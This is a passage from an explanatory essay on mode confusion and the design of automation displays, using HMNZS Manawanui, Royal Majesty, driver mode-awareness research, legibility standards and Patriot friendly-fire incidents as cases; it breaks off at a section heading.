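If pilots read a label without working out its consequences, the display could state them. NASA researchers tested this idea in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary and colleagues, 1998). They surveyed airline pilots, who reported that the automation often surprised them. They then built a mode display that described the vertical guidance by what the aircraft was doing instead of by the control mode's name.

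Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete flight in a simulator. One group had special training in the decision logic of the vertical guidance, another had the same training and the new display, and the third had neither. Pilots with the training performed better than those without it, and pilots with both performed better still. These results are encouraging, but no group had the display without the training, so the experiment did not measure how much the display would help the pilots who need it most, those who have never learned the logic.

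Mumaw later proposed an "interpreter display", which shows what the active modes mean for the flight. It is a more realistic remedy for aircraft already in service than Boeing's seven-mode concept, which would require a new autopilot, but it leaves the existing modes as complex as before.

An interpreter on Asiana 214 might have shown "Autothrottle is not controlling speed" instead of "HOLD". A pilot could act on that message without having studied the autothrottle. However, it takes longer to read than "HOLD" and does not help a pilot who is not looking at the display. The interpreter also has to give the right explanation in every combination of modes, because a crew will trust a plain sentence more readily than a cryptic code.

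A drawn path can be quicker to understand than a sentence. A line that crosses a reef on the map will alarm even an operator who has forgotten which mode is on. The path is usually calculated as if the current mode and targets will stay the same. If an armed mode is about to engage, the display has to include its effect, or the path will be wrong just when the vehicle starts to turn.

### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

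HMNZS *Manawanui* was a New Zealand navy diving and survey ship. On the evening of 5 October 2024, it was mapping uncharted water beside a reef on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. The crew lost the ship because they did not realise that the autopilot was on. The main source is the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, which combined data from the ship's voyage recorder with evidence from 64 witnesses.

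Two thrusters drove and steered the ship. When an officer had the ship "in hand" (under manual control), both thrusters followed the bridge controls. Under autopilot, the starboard thruster did most of the steering, and the port one stayed pointing fore and aft.

The ship was sailing back and forth along survey lines, so it changed frequently between autopilot and hand steering. The mode changed four times in one nine-minute period. The officer of the watch, who had charge of the ship, switched to hand steering for a turn at 18:04, and the ship was back in autopilot by 18:06. It was in hand steering again by 18:11:25 for a turn onto a heading of 340 degrees, towards the land, and back in autopilot at about 18:13:08.

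According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the leg towards the reef was only the first part of a longer turn. The officer meant to continue turning to starboard until the ship was heading east. He may have correctly remembered taking manual control for this turn but forgotten that the autopilot had come on since. This is an inference from the sequence of events, as the recorder does not show what he believed at that moment.

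| Time | Order from the bridge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | Turn to starboard | The thrusters kept the ship on 340 degrees |
| 18:15:53 | Both thrusters to 90 degrees, with about 75 per cent power | The ship did not turn |
| 18:16:43 | Both thrusters astern, at 80 per cent | The actual angle clearly differed from the ordered one |
| 18:17:00 | Full power | Both thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead |
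| 18:17:59 | | The ship first hit the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | Engines shut down | The demand and response readings fell to zero |
| 18:27:40 | Autopilot disengaged | The thrusters responded again |

The ship was moving at about 6 knots when the trouble began. Its acceleration suggests that the thrusters responded to commands for more power but not to commands for direction. If so, each attempt to brake drove the ship faster towards the reef, and the fault was harder to recognise because the controls still partly worked.

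After the first impact the ship travelled another 365 metres, striking the reef repeatedly, before it stuck fast. (The navy's earlier statement gave 635 metres.) Everyone abandoned ship that evening. The ship later caught fire, capsized and sank.

#### A mismatch with two explanations

The officer noticed early on that the ship was not following his orders. At 18:15:57, 70 seconds after the first order that had no effect, he reported "no steering to starboard" to the more senior officer supervising him. From then on he said repeatedly that the ship was not doing what he wanted. He concluded that the thrusters had failed.

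Comparing demand and response cannot show why a thruster is not following its control. The thruster may be broken, or the autopilot may be controlling it, and the readings look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, the crew needed to know which mode the ship was in, and the best place to show the mode would have been beside the mismatched readings.

The officers had other reasons to suspect a breakdown. At 18:13:36, less than half a minute after the autopilot came on, the two of them had begun to discuss machinery breakdown drills and when to get the anchors ready. A few minutes later they had what looked like a breakdown. The conversation would have brought the idea readily to mind, though we can only guess whether it shaped their diagnosis. The ship had also sailed a day late because of a thruster defect. At 18:15:20 an alarm on the electronic chart began to sound, and the recorder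 picked up no comment on it.

#### How the bridge showed that the autopilot was on

The Court's published report does not describe how the bridge indicated autopilot. The caption of an archive photograph in gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* identifies an autopilot button and the thruster controls, but does not mention whether the button lit up or whether a screen elsewhere named the mode.

The Court inferred the mode from the thrusters, classing the ship in its timeline as "in autopilot" whenever the port thruster stayed fore and aft while the starboard one made the steering corrections. An officer who knew the ship well might have recognised the same pattern if he could see both thrusters' angles and had time to think about them.

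Anything more about the design is inference. The crew were under great stress and looking for a mechanical fault, and they did not register whatever mode indication the bridge had. This is a reason to doubt that the indication was prominent enough for an emergency, but it does not prove that it was missing or poorer than on other ships.

One remedy would be for the ship's computer to sound an alert, such as "Autopilot steering, controls not connected", when somebody moves the thruster controls while the autopilot is on. This would work even if nobody was looking at a mode display. The alert would reach the officer as he made the mistake, and it would rarely go off otherwise. Alternatively, a large movement of the controls could disconnect the autopilot, as a firm push does on the modified Airbus. But somebody could knock a control by accident and leave the ship with nobody steering it, so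 this design would need its own alert.

#### The check that nobody made

The navy had a procedure that would have revealed the problem without the crew having to diagnose it. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Manawanui Bridge Check Off Cards* (2025) reproduces the thruster-failure card from the navy's navigation manual. (The ship's own copies are not available.) The first step on the card is to take the ship in hand and test control of the thruster. Only if that fails should the crew take the thrust off and then stop the thruster, using the emergency stop button if it still will not stop.

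The order of the steps is sensible because switching to manual takes only a moment, does no harm if the thruster has failed, and restores control if the autopilot was the cause. If the crew had started following the card when the officer first reported no steering, they would have had two minutes before the ship struck. The Court listed the failure to follow the card among the direct causes, along with the heading towards land and the loss of awareness that the autopilot was on.

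The Court put heavy weight on training. The supervising officer had not completed all the courses on the thrusters, and neither that officer nor the captain held the navy's endorsement for this ship. The officer of the watch held the endorsement, but the Court found that he had not done the required courses. Engineering breakdown drills were scheduled for that morning, but the crew did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef.

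Training does not fully explain why the crew were slow to notice the mode, however, because officers who arrived later with the right training did not spot it quickly either. The captain reached the bridge at 18:17:20 with an officer who had completed thruster training and was endorsed for the ship. After the grounding, another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls. Somebody selected backup control for both thrusters at about 18:20, but this had no effect. Nobody asked about taking the ship out of "auto" until 18:27:34. By then the crew were also searching for flooding and preparing boats, so their slowness is weaker evidence about the display than their slowness in the first three minutes.

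The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, including training and experience, supervision, procedures, haste, distraction and leadership. The console is not among them. The Court found no evidence that the ship had lost power or suffered a steering or control failure, but equipment can work as designed and still be hard to read. The chief of navy did touch on design when he said that the lack of commonality across the fleet forced people to adapt each time they changed ships.

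Three naval officers face a court martial over the loss of HMNZS Manawanui, on charges that include negligently causing or permitting a ship to be lost (Otago Daily Times, *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui*). The captain's barrister said she denies the charges against her (Baird Maritime, *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*).

### Whether drivers know who is driving

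Car drivers face similar changes of mode, with far less training than a naval officer. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car assists with steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and drivers may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes the systems feel more like Level 3, and some cars offer both levels.

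A driver who believes the car is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2 may stop watching the road, even though Level 2 relies on the driver to watch it. Some carmakers put the mode indicator where the driver can hardly miss it. General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, has a light bar on the rim of the steering wheel. It glows green while the car is steering and turns blue when the driver temporarily takes over steering with the system still on. The blue light marks the overridden state that surprised Degani on the ramp.

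To find out whether such displays work, researchers need to measure what drivers believe. Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that many studies do this badly. They know of no standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes, and the studies they reviewed use different definitions of it. Some researchers define it as knowing the current mode and what the car will do next. Others also include knowing which modes the car has.

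Plum and Shi use a distinction from Kurpiers and colleagues between two types of mode awareness. Type 1 is general knowledge of the modes and what each one does, and Type 2 is knowing which mode is active now. Two New Zealand ships that ran aground within four months of each other illustrate the difference. The crew of *Manawanui* lacked Type 2 awareness. They had used the autopilot all afternoon and knew how to disengage it, but did not realise it was on.

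The grounding of the ferry *Aratere* in June 2024 involved a Type 1 gap. The ship had received a new steering control system a few weeks earlier. As it left Picton with 47 people on board, the crew engaged the autopilot too soon. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Fines Ferry Operator for Grounding and Lack of Crew Training* (2026), they saw that the ferry was heading for the shore but did not know how to override the system. A brighter autopilot light would therefore not have helped them. New Zealand's maritime regulator blamed the operator's training and the way it handled the equipment change, and a court ordered the company to pay NZ$400,000 in fines and costs.

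Most driving studies infer mode awareness from behaviour. They record where drivers look, whether they take up other activities and how they react when the automation makes an error, and often add a questionnaire. If a driver behaves suitably for the mode, the researchers assume the driver knows which mode is active. Plum and Shi point out that a driver can behave suitably without knowing the mode, or know the mode and still behave unsuitably.

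| What the driver believes | Behaves suitably for the mode | Behaves unsuitably |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the mode | Mode awareness | Misuse, such as texting despite knowing the rules |
| Wrong about the mode | Luck, or an interface that steers them to the right action | Mode error |

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 drivers use a Level 2 system in a simulator and 30 of them start texting. A study that counts behaviour would report mode confusion in 30 per cent. But suppose 18 of the 30 know they should be watching the road and text anyway, while 8 of the 70 who keep watching believe the car is at Level 3 but don't trust it. Then the confused drivers are the other 12 who text and the 8 who watch, or 20 per cent. The study has misclassified 26 drivers, because it wrongly counted 18 as confused and missed 8 who were.

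A clearer mode display can help the 20 drivers who are confused, but it will not help the 18 who are texting on purpose. For them, a car maker would do better to install a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. If a published error rate combines the two groups, readers may conclude that a good display is useless, or attribute to the display an improvement that came from the camera.

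Plum and Shi make an argument about method and report no error rates of their own. They recommend combining several measures, so that one can rule out possibilities that another leaves open. A researcher might pause the simulator without warning, ask the driver which mode is active and what the driver's own duties are, and compare the answers with eye-tracking data and the driver's reaction when the automation fails. They also warn against treating awareness as all or nothing. A driver may know that the car is steering itself and still be wrong about who has to watch for a stopped lorry ahead.

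## Making displays readable

A correct, well-worded mode label is useless if the operator cannot read it from the chair. The letters may be too small, sunlight may fall on the screen, or many other messages may surround the label. Designers can calculate some of these effects before the station is built.

Oury and Ritter's *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems* cites a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley of the operator errors behind aviation disasters. In about 75 per cent of the disasters, the main failure was missing or misreading necessary information. In only about 20 per cent was it failing to understand the information. But in 35 per cent, the information was available and the operator did not attend to it, a problem that larger letters may not solve.

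### How large a character has to be

How large a character looks depends on its height and its distance from the eye. Engineers combine the two in the visual angle, which is the angle at the eye between the top of the character and the bottom. They measure it in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. Half the character's height and the viewing distance form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so for a viewing distance d and a visual angle θ, the height h is:

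h = 2d tan(θ/2)

Suppose a character has to subtend 20 arcminutes, a third of a degree. Its height must be twice the viewing distance times 0.00291, the tangent of half that angle. That is 4.1 mm on a desk screen 70 cm away and 11.6 mm on a wall screen 2 m away.

*MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a U.S. military standard for display symbols, uses a simpler formula for symbol size, the viewing distance times the tangent of the whole angle. At such small angles, the two formulas give nearly the same result. In the standard's example, the symbol for a single friendly track, viewed from 50 cm, is 3.7 mm across, or about 25 arcminutes.

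The angle an operator needs depends on the task. The FAA's *Color Use in Air Traffic Control System Displays* (2020) sets minimum angles for air traffic controllers' screens. It takes them from more general military, nuclear, space and office standards, so they are a reasonable guide for other control stations. The heights in the table are calculated with the formula.

| Text or symbol | Minimum angle (arcminutes) | Height at 70 cm | Height at 2 m |
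|---|---|---|---|
| Label inside a symbol | 10 | 2.0 mm | 5.8 mm |
| Text that the operator need not read quickly | 16 | 3.3 mm | 9.3 mm |
| Single letter or symbol | 20 | 4.1 mm | 11.6 mm |
| Short text that the operator must read quickly | 24 | 4.9 mm | 14.0 mm |
| Single symbol whose colour matters | 30 | 6.1 mm | 17.5 mm |

The FAA also sets a maximum of 30 arcminutes for lines of text. Very large letters take space from everything else on the screen.

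On the *McCain*, the box showing which station had control used text only slightly larger than ordinary document text. If its capitals were 3.5 mm high, which is a guess, they subtended about 17 arcminutes at 70 cm. That is large enough to read at leisure, but well below the 24 arcminutes needed for quick reading. To an officer standing 2 m away, they would have subtended 6 arcminutes, close to the smallest letters that normal eyesight can make out.

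### Contrast and glare

Text also has to differ in brightness from its background. Engineers measure this difference as a contrast ratio, the luminance of the brighter area divided by that of the darker one. Luminance is the amount of light a surface sends towards the eye, in candelas per square metre. The FAA requires a ratio of at least 3:1 in the brightest light the screen will be used in. Several other standards recommend 7:1, and the FAA considers 7:1 prudent where a weather map might appear behind the text.

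The brightest expected light matters because reflections add the same luminance to the text and the background, which lowers the contrast ratio. If the text has a luminance of 150 and the background 1, the ratio in a dark room is 150:1. Daylight reflecting off the screen that adds 100 to both reduces the ratio to 250:101, or about 2.5:1, which is below the minimum. Researchers have measured up to 55,200 lux at the screens in U.S. control towers, while informal night-time readings in two windowless control centres averaged 10 lux. A ship's bridge goes from daylight to near darkness every evening.

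At night the screen can be too bright. The operator's eyes adapt to the brightest thing in view, which makes a dim paper chart or a dark window harder to see. The FAA therefore limits the brightest part of the screen to three times the luminance of the brightest object around it. In a room lit at 38 lux, white paper has a luminance of about 11 cd/m², so the screen should not exceed about 32 cd/m². That is far too dim for daytime, so the operator needs a brightness control that adjusts the whole display and keeps the contrast between its parts.

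### Why colour needs a second cue

Colour draws the eye. One red symbol among fifty white ones is easy to find, whereas one L among fifty Ts takes a search. However, the FAA forbids using colour alone to convey critical information, so a second cue, such as shape, size, position or wording, must convey the same meaning.

Some operators cannot tell certain colours apart. In 2006 about 0.6 per cent of the FAA's workforce had colour-vision defects but were medically cleared to work. Brightness does not count as a second cue alongside colour, because people who have trouble seeing red also perceive its brightness differently.

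Operators with normal colour vision have trouble with colour too. Small symbols look paler than large ones, so the minimum size rises from 20 to 30 arcminutes when colour matters. Glare washes colours out, and a coloured background changes the apparent colour of anything on top of it. Colours, especially red and green, are harder to recognise at the edge of vision. Pure blue text on black tends to look blurred.

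Standards differ on how many colours a display can use. Several set a limit between five and eight. The FAA finds no clear justification for such low limits and allows 24, citing an experiment in which six of seven people reliably named the same 24 colours. But the colours were shown on rectangles up to 2.9 degrees across, nearly six times the FAA's minimum size for a colour-coded symbol, and the participants did not have to remember what each colour meant. The FAA still advises using as few colours as possible, and its standard palette for alerts and other critical information has 11.

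A colour can also have two meanings. On Asiana 214, the word "HOLD" was green because the mode was active. Green is also the usual colour for "normal", so the label gave no sign that the autothrottle had stopped protecting the aircraft's speed.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

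The antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver changed to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. It does not fully allow for wind and current. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second. From then on, its 3-by-3.5-inch screen showed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The receiver also had a switch for triggering an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

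The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions. Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, had designed it to label its data as GPS in either mode and to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid in a separate status field, which the autopilot did not read. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or stop transmitting. In either case, the autopilot would have highlighted the problem on every navigation and radar display on the bridge. The NTSB linked the bridge system's design deficiencies to such mismatches between its components.

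To catch position errors, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But after the cable failed, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log. The two positions agreed, so the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. According to the NTSB report, the crew failed to notice the drift for more than 34 hours, although the report's time stamps give a little over 33 hours from the final loss of signal to the grounding. A drift of 17 miles in that time averages about half a knot, which is too slow for anyone to feel.

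#### Why nobody saw two letters

All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" on the receiver before the grounding, though they knew what both meant. After the grounding, the crew noticed them at once. Small lettering does not fully explain why the officers missed them, because every hour they read the ship's latitude and longitude from the same small screen and plotted them on the chart. They were close enough to read the letters, but they were looking at the screen for the coordinates.

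The officers had also come to rely on a backup, the autopilot's loud alarm, because in earlier GPS failures the positions had usually jumped about and set it off. They stopped checking the primary indication. The NTSB called this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry. On this voyage the alarm stayed silent, so the officers had no reason to suspect the receiver.

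A radar map also showed the ship exactly on its planned track. The NTSB thought this detailed picture helped persuade the officers that all was well. When the captain visited the bridge, he checked the map against the positions on the chart, and they matched because both came from the same receiver.

The crew had other evidence that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at about the expected time and took it for the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, without identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water ahead. A separate radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, showed the correct position when the crew checked it after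 the grounding.

The NTSB's probable cause had four parts: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's inadequate training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The design is most to blame for the first day, when the ship was in the open ocean and the two labels were almost the only clue on the displays the officers used. In the last few hours, the officers also had lights, buoys and shallow water to go by, and ordinary seamanship would have saved the ship.

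### Arranging the screens

Larger letters might have helped the *Royal Majesty*'s officers a little, but putting the warning on the radar map would have helped more. They judged the ship's progress from that map, and nothing on it showed that the position was an estimate. To show the uncertainty together with the position, a designer could draw an estimated position as a hollow symbol instead of a solid one, or surround it with a circle that grows with the possible error.

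Displays should follow what designers call grouping by task, with everything the operator needs for one decision in one place, even if it comes from several devices. To check the *Royal Majesty*'s position, an officer had to bring together the GPS position, the Loran-C position and the depth of water. All three were available, but the bridge system used only one position receiver at a time and could not show both positions together. The depth appeared on the main console only if somebody pressed a button, and the depth recorder was in the chart room.

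The most important information also needs a fixed place. An operator who always finds the active mode in the same corner can check it at a glance and will notice if it is missing. If the mode indicator moves, or disappears when the operator opens another page, the operator has to search for it. At Nogales, the pilot's normal engine readings vanished when he changed consoles, so during an emergency he was looking for them on a screen where they did not appear.

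Adding screens can keep more information in fixed places, but it spreads the information over a wider area. If the main screen is 70 cm from the operator and a second screen is centred 60 cm to its side, the second screen is about 92 cm from the operator's eyes. Its text has to be roughly 30 per cent larger to look the same size, even if the screen is angled to face the operator. The second screen is also about 40 degrees off to the side, so an operator watching the main screen could easily miss a symbol there turning from green to red. Movement or flashing is easier to notice at the edge of vision, and a sound can prompt the operator to turn and look.

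Text over live video is a further problem for drone stations because the background keeps changing. White text with a luminance of 200 has a contrast of 20:1 over dark sea with a luminance of 10. Over a sunlit cloud with a luminance of 150, its contrast is 1.3:1 and it almost disappears. The FAA requires text on controllers' screens to meet the minimum contrast against every background on which it may appear, which is hard to achieve with letters placed directly over video. A solid dark box behind the text meets the requirement but hides some of the picture. Putting critical text in a strip outside the video avoids the problem and also gives the text a fixed place.

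### Alarms ranked by urgency

Operators can miss one alarm among others. At Syracuse, both crew members missed the message about the condition lever, and at Nogales, the warning for a stopped engine was no more prominent than one for a minor fault.

The FAA's colour scheme gives controllers' displays a simple ranking. The examples in the table are invented ones for a drone station.

| Colour | What the operator has to do | Example |
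|---|---|---|
| Flashing red | Act at once (nobody has acknowledged the alarm) | The engine has stopped |
| Steady red | Act at once (somebody has acknowledged it) | The engine is still stopped |
| Orange or amber | Attend at once, though action can wait | The data link is weakening |
| Yellow | Neither attend nor act at once | One of two spare batteries has failed |
| Blue | Nothing, as this is for information | The camera has finished recording |

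Alerts should be ranked by how serious the outcome is and how long the operator has to prevent it, so the same fault may move up the list. A low-fuel alert can be yellow when the aircraft has two hours' flying left and is one hour from home, but it has to turn red well before the margin runs out. The most urgent alert should appear at the top of the list, with a sound that is not used for minor faults.

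Flashing attracts attention, but text that flashes on and off is hard to read. The FAA forbids it and suggests alternating the text between normal and extra brightness, or swapping the colours of the text and its background, so that the operator can read the message throughout.

False or pointless alarms undermine any ranking of alarms. Officers on the *Royal Majesty* normally set the depth alarm to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero to stop it sounding continuously, and investigators found it still at zero after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the usual setting would have warned the second officer in time to act, possibly 40 minutes before the ship ran aground. He was at fault for not checking the setting, but the design relied on somebody remembering to restore it on every voyage. The alarm could have restored it automatically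 once the ship reached deep water, or the console could have shown "Depth alarm off" beside the map.

### What researchers have measured in drone stations

Waraich and colleagues estimated in 2013 that human factors played a part in 69 per cent of unmanned aircraft accidents, according to *A10*, a report for the FAA on the physical design of drone control stations (Babski-Reeves, Burch and colleagues, 2017). That figure covers the physical workstation and every other kind of interaction between people and machines, so it does not show how many of these accidents involved a display that was hard to read.

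The researchers found more than 150 articles on drone stations, but about 85 per cent dealt with displays, warnings and other subjects outside the report's scope, and few gave dimensions for a workstation. The researchers therefore took most of their recommendations from general office and military standards, and surveyed and interviewed experienced drone pilots to fill some of the gaps. Using general standards is reasonable for desk height or letter size, since the operator's body and eyes are the same in either job. They are less reliable for a pilot who works outdoors with a portable station, because glare is a bigger problem there than in an office. The report illustrates a hood that shades the screen from the sun.

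According to the accident investigations, the pilot in Nevada read the word "BETA" and discussed it, and a technician walking into the station in the Seychelles read the message about the landing gear. Both messages were legible to somebody in the station, so applying the visual-angle formula to either screen would not have revealed their faults. "BETA" failed because it looked the same in an emergency as in routine use, and the landing-gear message failed because nothing drew the crew's attention to it in time.

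To measure how much a redesigned display would help, researchers would need to present crews with the same failure on the old screen and the new one, then record how long they take to notice it and whether they respond correctly. The accident total and these individual cases can't provide that comparison. NASA's experiment with airline mode displays came close to it. A drone trial would also need to include messages that are easy to read but easy to ignore.

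## Weapon systems that can engage automatically

In some air-defence systems, the computer launches a missile unless the operator stops it. The crew may have only seconds to work out whether the object on the screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Overlooking a message is therefore more serious than on most consoles, where it leaves the operator less time to correct a fault.

The U.S. Army's Patriot is among the best documented of these systems. A battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew sits at screens. The radar detects objects in the sky, and the computer builds a track for each one. A track is a running record of an object's position, speed and height. The computer classifies the tracks, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles, and ranks the threatening ones by urgency. The crew adds information the radar cannot supply,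 such as flight plans and reports from headquarters. Depending on the mode, either the crew or the computer decides whether to fire.

### Approval and veto

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with air-defence systems. He explains that Patriot has two engagement modes, which differ in what happens if the crew does nothing.

| | Semi-automatic (approval) | Automatic (veto) |
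|---|---|---|
| To launch a missile | The operator must authorise it | The operator need do nothing |
| To prevent a launch | The operator need do nothing | The operator must stop it |
| After a launch | The operator can abort the missile in flight | The operator can abort the missile in flight |
| Main risk if the crew is distracted | An enemy missile gets through | A missile hits a friendly aircraft |

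These modes roughly match two neighbouring levels on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces. At level 5 the computer acts on its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. An operator's hesitation therefore delays the action at level 5 but can allow it at level 6.

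The Army wanted a veto mode because ballistic missiles are fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile approaches at 1.5 km per second and the radar first tracks it 75 km away. The battery must hit it at least 15 km away, and the missile gets that close in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the interceptor must launch within 25 seconds of the first track. If classification takes ten of those seconds, the crew has 15 left. In that time they could glance at a symbol and press a button, but they could hardly telephone headquarters to ask whose aircraft is in the area.

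The crew would spend those 15 seconds looking for a reason to fire in approval mode, but a reason not to fire in veto mode. In veto mode they might also get less than 15 seconds, because the computer need not wait until the last possible moment to fire. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", places in the sequence where an operator can influence one engagement without taking back the whole job.

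### How automatic mode became routine

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system was intended for nuclear war. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where many aircraft fly, and its tracks are much easier to misclassify than Safeguard's.

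Early studies of Patriot, in which Hawley took part, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled unusual or ambiguous tracks poorly. When the Army introduced Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army emerged from the war confident in the system and continued to rely on automatic mode. It also began using less experienced crews and gave them less training.

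In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against this course. By his own account, a warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The 1992 version was never published, but the research on automation that it summarised was already available to the Army.

### Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They challenged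 the track electronically, got no reply and launched in self-defence.

In another incident, the pilot of a U.S. F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it after the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, Fox News reported. Then, on 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the computer falsely indicated an incoming ballistic missile.

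The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. It cautioned that each involved a complex chain of failures and that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The Tornado incident has the fullest public record.

### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and an aircraft descending towards the airfield also fitted them. The board wanted much tighter rules, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. With tighter rules, however, a battery could fail to recognise a missile that nobody knew the enemy possessed.

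Under the rules, failure to answer the electronic challenge was also a sign of a hostile missile. Military aircraft carry a transponder called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers such challenges with a code. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which the cockpit did not always display. There were procedures for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew of the failure. The board also found that the instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading.

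The battery could send the encrypted challenge, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, the missing codes would have made no difference that night.

A missing reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a battery without the right codes. A console could help the crew tell these apart by showing "Mode 1 not checked" beside the track, so they would know they had made only part of the check.

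#### What the crew could find out in a minute

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their screens lacked most of the information that might have changed their minds. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

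The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for their own radar, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. A label such as "anti-radiation missile" does not show how well the track fits that category. If the console had shown that the match was recent, or that it depended on the aircraft's descent, the crew would have had some reason to wait a few more seconds.

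A different engagement mode might not have saved this aircraft, because an operator who trusts the system's label for a target will approve the launch in semi-automatic mode and fail to veto it in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch and did so, but does not name the mode. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

The official accounts emphasise different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's view that the misidentification resulted from the failed transponder and that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as a cause because they were too weak to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft. The transponder was only one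 of the eight groups of contributory factors the board named.

### An order that launched a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode and had the crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

In autopilot terms, this arrangement left automatic engagement armed, and bringing a launcher to ready would trigger it. When the false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries under him were in automatic mode, a launcher came off standby and fired.

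Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, under pressure, what a ready launcher would do in that mode. Either way, it was a mode error, since the same order would have been harmless with the batteries in semi-automatic. The error was hard to catch because the director was at a different station from the battery crews, and the order passed between people who each knew only part of the situation.

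The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, but there was none, and it found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and his case is fairly strong. To abort in time, the director had to realise during the missile's flight that his order had caused a launch, that the track was false and that a friendly aircraft was nearby.

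Several designs would have given commanders their second look with less risk. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic is the obvious one, though it would have slowed the response to a real missile. The console could also have displayed "Ready will fire at track now" before accepting the ready command, or switched back to semi-automatic whenever a launcher came off standby. These options are inferences from the sequence of events, and nobody has reported testing them on Patriot.

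### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

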